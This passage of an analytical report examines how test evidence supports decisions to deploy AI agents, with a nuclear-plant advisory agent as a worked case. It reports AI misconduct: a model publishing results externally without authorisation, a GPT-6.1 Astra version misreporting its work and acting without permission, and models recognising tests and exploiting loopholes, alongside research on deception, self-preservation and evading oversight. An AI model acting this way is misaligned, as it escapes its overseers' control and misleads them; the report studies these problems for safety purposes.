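Going back to an earlier stage prevents further harm but may not undo what has already happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result that its long-horizon model had published on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark, also found the method and built on it. The model had released only a better way to train a small language model, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if it had published a customer's records or a working attack on a bank.

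The model had done this before anyone outside OpenAI could use it. Internal use is therefore already a form of deployment, since it involves real accounts and networks and sometimes real victims. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. A developer therefore needs a condition for starting internal use, as OpenAI introduced for Astra, as well as one for public release.

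Outsiders usually can't check what happens during internal use. In November, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company, initially for models in training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the plan for Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

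Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

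Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. If Apollo reports finding no attempted subversion during internal use, readers will need to know how much of that use it examined and how many attempts the monitoring would have missed.

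## Using test evidence to decide on an AI agent's release

To justify releasing an agent, a developer needs both a good test record and an argument that the record applies to the deployment setting. That argument rests on several premises about the test, the agent and the conditions of use, and a regulator can check each premise separately.

### The premises of a release decision

| Premise | Evidence for it | If the evidence is missing |
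|---|---|---|
| The developer has stated the claim and the operating limits | A maximum failure rate, with the users, tools and conditions it covers | State them before running the test |
| The test represents those conditions | A count of real cases by type, and a comparison of the test equipment with the real equipment | Limit the agent's permissions to what the test covered |
| The measure captures the harm | Expert checks on a sample of passes and failures | Grade the runs again, or repeat them with a better measure |
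| The sample is large enough | Enough independent trials to put the upper limit on the failure rate below the stated maximum | Test more, or make a weaker claim |
| The agent behaves alike in both settings | Matched cases from the test and from real operation, and trials with and without signs of a test | Start in stages, with safeguards that don't depend on the agent |
| The developer controls changes after the test | A record of every version, with repeat tests after each change | Go back to the version that passed, or test the new one |

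Sometimes none of these responses is enough. If a failure would be catastrophic, and the developer has neither a convincing test nor a safeguard that works whatever the agent does, the agent shouldn't be on the market. This holds even if nobody has proved the agent dangerous, because its real failure rate is unknown when a premise is missing.

Small doubts about separate premises also add up. A developer who is 95% sure of each of the six premises may be only 70% sure that they all hold.

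Developers can easily choose a measure that misses the harm. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend judging an agent on how it worked as well as on the outcome, for example by how often it broke a constraint and how often attackers succeeded. They cite a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose private data without the user doing anything. A test that checked only whether the assistant summarised emails accurately would have missed this flaw.

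A bad result can justify holding a model back even when the premises are too weak for a good result to justify release. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could make this decision by comparing the model with the existing one, without knowing how often customers would have met either problem.

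### An agent that guides operators

Suppose a nuclear plant wants an agent to guide its crews through emergency procedures. The agent reads the plant's instruments and tells the crew which step to take next, but it can't operate any equipment.

The supplier's claim that the agent "helps crews respond safely" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, in accidents that start at full power with no more than one failed instrument, the agent gives a wrong instruction on no more than 1 in 200 steps, and crews take fewer wrong actions with it than without it. Limiting the claim to certain conditions works only if somebody can tell when the plant is outside them. The crew may not know that a second instrument has failed, so the plant would need software that compares instrument readings and switches the agent off when too many disagree.

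The four conditions for nuclear simulator tests apply to this agent with some changes. For system representation, the testers need the plant's own full-scope simulator, ordinary licensed crews, and the same data connections the agent would use in the plant. A simulator can calculate a clean value for every instrument, but real sensors drift, so the testers should add faults like this. They should also include accidents that the procedures don't cover, as happened at Three Mile Island, to see whether the agent reports that no step fits or keeps giving instructions. If a procedure contains a wrong valve number, the agent will probably repeat it, so the plant still has to check its written procedures as it always has.

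Performance representation requires measuring the crew as well as the agent. Experts can judge whether each of the agent's instructions was right and came in time. But a crew that follows correct instructions may bring the reactor to a safe state without understanding how. Testers can check the crew's understanding by switching the agent off halfway through some scenarios and seeing whether the crew can carry on alone.

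For the test to be valid, neither the crews nor the agent should have seen the scenarios before. The supplier has to keep the scenarios out of the agent's training data, and its engineers mustn't use them to refine the agent's instructions. Each crew should work through some scenarios with the agent and others of similar difficulty without it.

Statistical conclusion validity is easier to achieve for the agent alone than for the crews, because testers can feed the agent recordings of past simulator runs. About 600 independent steps without a mistake would support the limit of 1 in 200. But 600 steps may come from only 15 runs of 40 steps each. If the agent tends to misread an accident at the start and then go wrong throughout, the test contains only 15 independent trials, and even with no mistakes in them, the agent might misread up to 18% of accidents. Testers also need live simulator runs,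 because the plant in a recording doesn't respond to the agent's instructions.

Even if the test meets all four conditions, the agent may behave differently in the plant, perhaps because it can tell from labels in the simulator's data that the accident isn't real. The plant can use the same labels in the simulator and in real operation. It can also run the agent silently at first, as the shop could with its refund agent. This would test the data connections and how the agent handles routine conditions, but probably not how it handles a serious accident.

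The plant also has to control which version of the agent its crews use. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and updates it overnight, the morning crew will have an agent that nobody has tested in their control room.

### Advising and acting

When an agent advises a crew instead of acting itself, the crew may catch its mistakes, depending on how carefully they check. In this invented comparison, the agent gives 50 wrong instructions in 10,000 steps, which is exactly its stated limit. Crews also take about 5 wrong actions when the agent's instructions are right.

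| | Wrong actions per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Crew without the agent | 20 |
| Crew with the agent, catching 90% of its mistakes | 10 |
| Crew with the agent, catching 60% of its mistakes | 25 |
| Agent operating the equipment itself | 50 |

The same agent can halve the number of wrong actions or increase it, depending on how many of its mistakes the crew catches. The break-even point is 70%, and no test of the agent alone would show whether a real crew catches more or less than that.

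Testers can estimate the catch rate by planting wrong instructions, much as Lochbaum proposed planting operators' mistakes. If 12 crews receive five each and catch 54 of the 60, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 96%. That range assumes independent trials, but each crew is tested five times. A crew that has just caught one wrong instruction will also be looking for the next, whereas a crew in the plant may have had years of good advice. The simulator result is therefore likely too favourable, and the plant should want a wide margin above 70%.

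Having the agent explain each instruction may help the crew check it. But Qi and colleagues warn that explanations that don't reflect how a system reached its answer can make people trust it too much. The testers could plant wrong instructions with and without explanations and compare how often the crew catches them.

How long the crew has to act also matters. In 20 minutes they can compare the instruction with the written procedure, but in 30 seconds they will probably have to accept it, and the agent is then nearly operating the plant itself.

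An agent that operates the plant needs further evidence, including evidence of what it does when a valve fails to respond or an operator tries to take over. It also needs limits outside its control, such as equipment that blocks dangerous commands from any source. If the advising agent did well in its tests, it might be reasonable to let it advise during accidents that develop slowly, while operators keep the written procedure open, but not to let it operate anything.

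### Tests of language models on nuclear tasks

Researchers have begun testing language models on parts of this work. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) compares models on the examination that human operators take, and studies adapting them through extra training and document lookup. Examination scores can show whether a model knows how a reactor works, but the questions supply the relevant facts. In an accident, an agent has to find those facts among many readings, some of them wrong.

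A pass mark set for people also relies on abilities that nearly all candidates have, such as keeping track of what a colleague has just done. It is unsafe to assume that AI models have these abilities, because a model can do well on expert questions and fail at much simpler tasks. A model could therefore pass the examination and still guide a crew poorly.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language model connected to physical equipment. An operator types a question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o interprets it and calls software to analyse the data. The system can report the testbed's power consumption and average heater temperatures. It multiplies voltage by current to get power, then multiplies that by 0.45 to estimate electrical output. A correct answer about output therefore shows that the agent applied the formula properly, but not that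 a real plant would convert 45% of its heat to electricity. Because the equipment is real, this is a better test of data handling than a simulated plant. But answering an operator's question about efficiency is much easier than deciding without being asked which emergency step comes next.

*A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) comes closer to emergency work. An event tree is a diagram of how an accident can branch, depending on which safety systems work. The researchers built agents to support operators' decisions and used Pygame, a set of programming tools for making video games, to build a sandbox for trying them out. The sandbox represents a simplified plant with a reactor core, pressurizer, steam generator, turbine, pumps and safety injection system. A model this simple is useful for developing agents and repeating cases easily, but it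 can't show how the agents would cope with the alarms, sensor faults and delays of a full control room.

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) is a case study on reactor control, where the agent acts rather than advises. Evidence that an agent can control a reactor wouldn't show that people can use its advice, since a controller doesn't have to persuade anyone or wait for an operator to find the right switch. None of these designs removes the need to test the agent with licensed crews on the plant's own simulator.

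### Evidence on loss of control

For general-purpose agents, the evidence behind release decisions may be getting weaker. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model's behaviour after release can therefore differ from its test results, and a developer could release it without discovering a dangerous ability.

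*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews how far this problem affects research on loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Some studies covered several properties, which gave 25 assessments. Three of the researchers rated each assessment separately and settled differences by majority vote. They asked whether the study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the findings would hold outside the experiment (external validity).

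The ratings produced a judgement on each property. "Plausible" here describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The last column shows the judgements that stricter and more lenient raters might reach.

| Property | Assessments | Judgement | Stricter to more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
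| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
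| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

External validity was the most consistent weakness, rated "proceed with caution" in 24 of the 25 assessments and "insufficient" in the other. The raters looked for narrow samples, unrealistic conditions, poor methods of drawing out a model's abilities, experimenters' choices that might have shaped the result, and evaluation awareness. Many of the studies used artificial crises or instructions that pushed the model towards the behaviour being tested. These studies show that the behaviour is possible, but give little information about how often it would occur in real operation.

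The method has weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, which probably favours striking results. They also used AI models to suggest flaws in each study, so the three raters shared some of the same input. Under their rules, a study can receive the strongest judgement with good ratings on two of the three criteria, even if its external validity is doubtful. One study that found evidence against situational awareness received the strongest judgement this way. This rule is wrong for a release decision, because a precise measurement in an unrealistic setting doesn't predict behaviour in the real one.

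The review also covers models only up to mid-2025. Its finding against situational awareness looks out of date on one point, because GPT-5.2 could label almost every traditional test correctly when asked.

Uuk and colleagues write that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't, for example, let a model try to copy itself across the real internet. They treat this as a limit on the evidence, not as a sign that the ability is absent. In such cases a developer can't show by testing that the agent will behave the same way in real operation, so the case for release has to rest on barriers and narrow permissions. Uuk and colleagues also recommend monitoring after release, but point out that it may come too late for the worst failures.

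The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers on the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must assess and mitigate. OpenAI applies such duties through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose risk assessments cover its released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get round human oversight. A regulator reading such an assessment should ask how its tests would score on external validity, since Uuk and colleagues found no study with a good rating for it.

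### Safety cases for AI

A safety case, which Boring and Lau recommended for control rooms, can bring the premises and their evidence together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) set out to rethink the foundations of these AI safety cases. Their definition ties each case to "a given context", so a case for letting the procedure agent advise at one plant wouldn't cover letting it operate valves there or advise at a plant with different procedures.

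In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed something similar for an earlier stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

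Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's safety process for training runs would work. A second person looks for flaws in the safety argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If nobody responds in time to a priority alert, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for stopping every affected run when a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety argument.

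The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers would track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block further progress. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public deployment.

The dissenting report is a good idea, because it gives somebody the job of attacking results that the team would be glad to accept. But the people with a veto all work for the company that would bear the cost of a delay. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and doubts that even the full list of measures would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Thezvi would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about how the agent behaves, and the next safeguard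 may be weaker.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls built into the system become more important. The argument for release therefore depends more on the model behaving the same way in testing and in use, which is one of the hardest premises to support.

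### Delay and exposure

Gathering realistic evidence takes time, so people who could benefit from an agent have to wait. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security after the Hugging Face incident caused significant costs and delays to its research. In August, much of the work was still on hold while engineers moved it to safer systems. The move also affected safety and alignment research, which OpenAI prioritized. Monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. OpenAI accepts that its newer requirements slow releases.

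How much harm a delay does depends on how often people would use the agent. Suppose the procedure agent would halve wrong actions, from 20 to 10 in 10,000 steps, and that the plant has one 40-step emergency every two years. Waiting a year would lead to about 0.02 extra wrong actions per plant, or one for every 50 plants that waited. That harm is small enough to justify waiting to find out whether crews really catch 90% of the agent's mistakes. Waiting does much more harm at a shop whose refund agent would handle thousands of requests a day, but the shop can also collect evidence faster and reverse most mistakes.

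Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* dispute that safety rules hold back innovation. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, argues that people adopt a technology more willingly when they trust that someone is managing its risks. This is plausible, though the article cites no measurements of the effect. Shahidi also points to aviation's accident investigations, which aim to prevent a recurrence rather than assign blame. If AI developers shared their failures in the same way, each could learn about some problems before they harmed its own customers.

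Demanding realistic tests can also put people at risk, because the most realistic test is real use. OpenAI's long-horizon model failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI took this as support for releasing systems step by step. This is a good argument for a small first stage after thorough testing, but a much weaker one for replacing the testing with real use. It is especially weak when the people who might be harmed haven't agreed to take part, as when a nuclear plant's operators try out a new agent during an accident and the plant's neighbours have no say.

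Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. For a single agent, a developer can often avoid both errors by starting with permissions that the existing evidence supports and widening them as more evidence arrives. But silent operation can't test whether a frightened crew would catch a wrong instruction. If only a real accident could show that, the plant should keep the agent out of any decision where one missed mistake could damage the reactor core.
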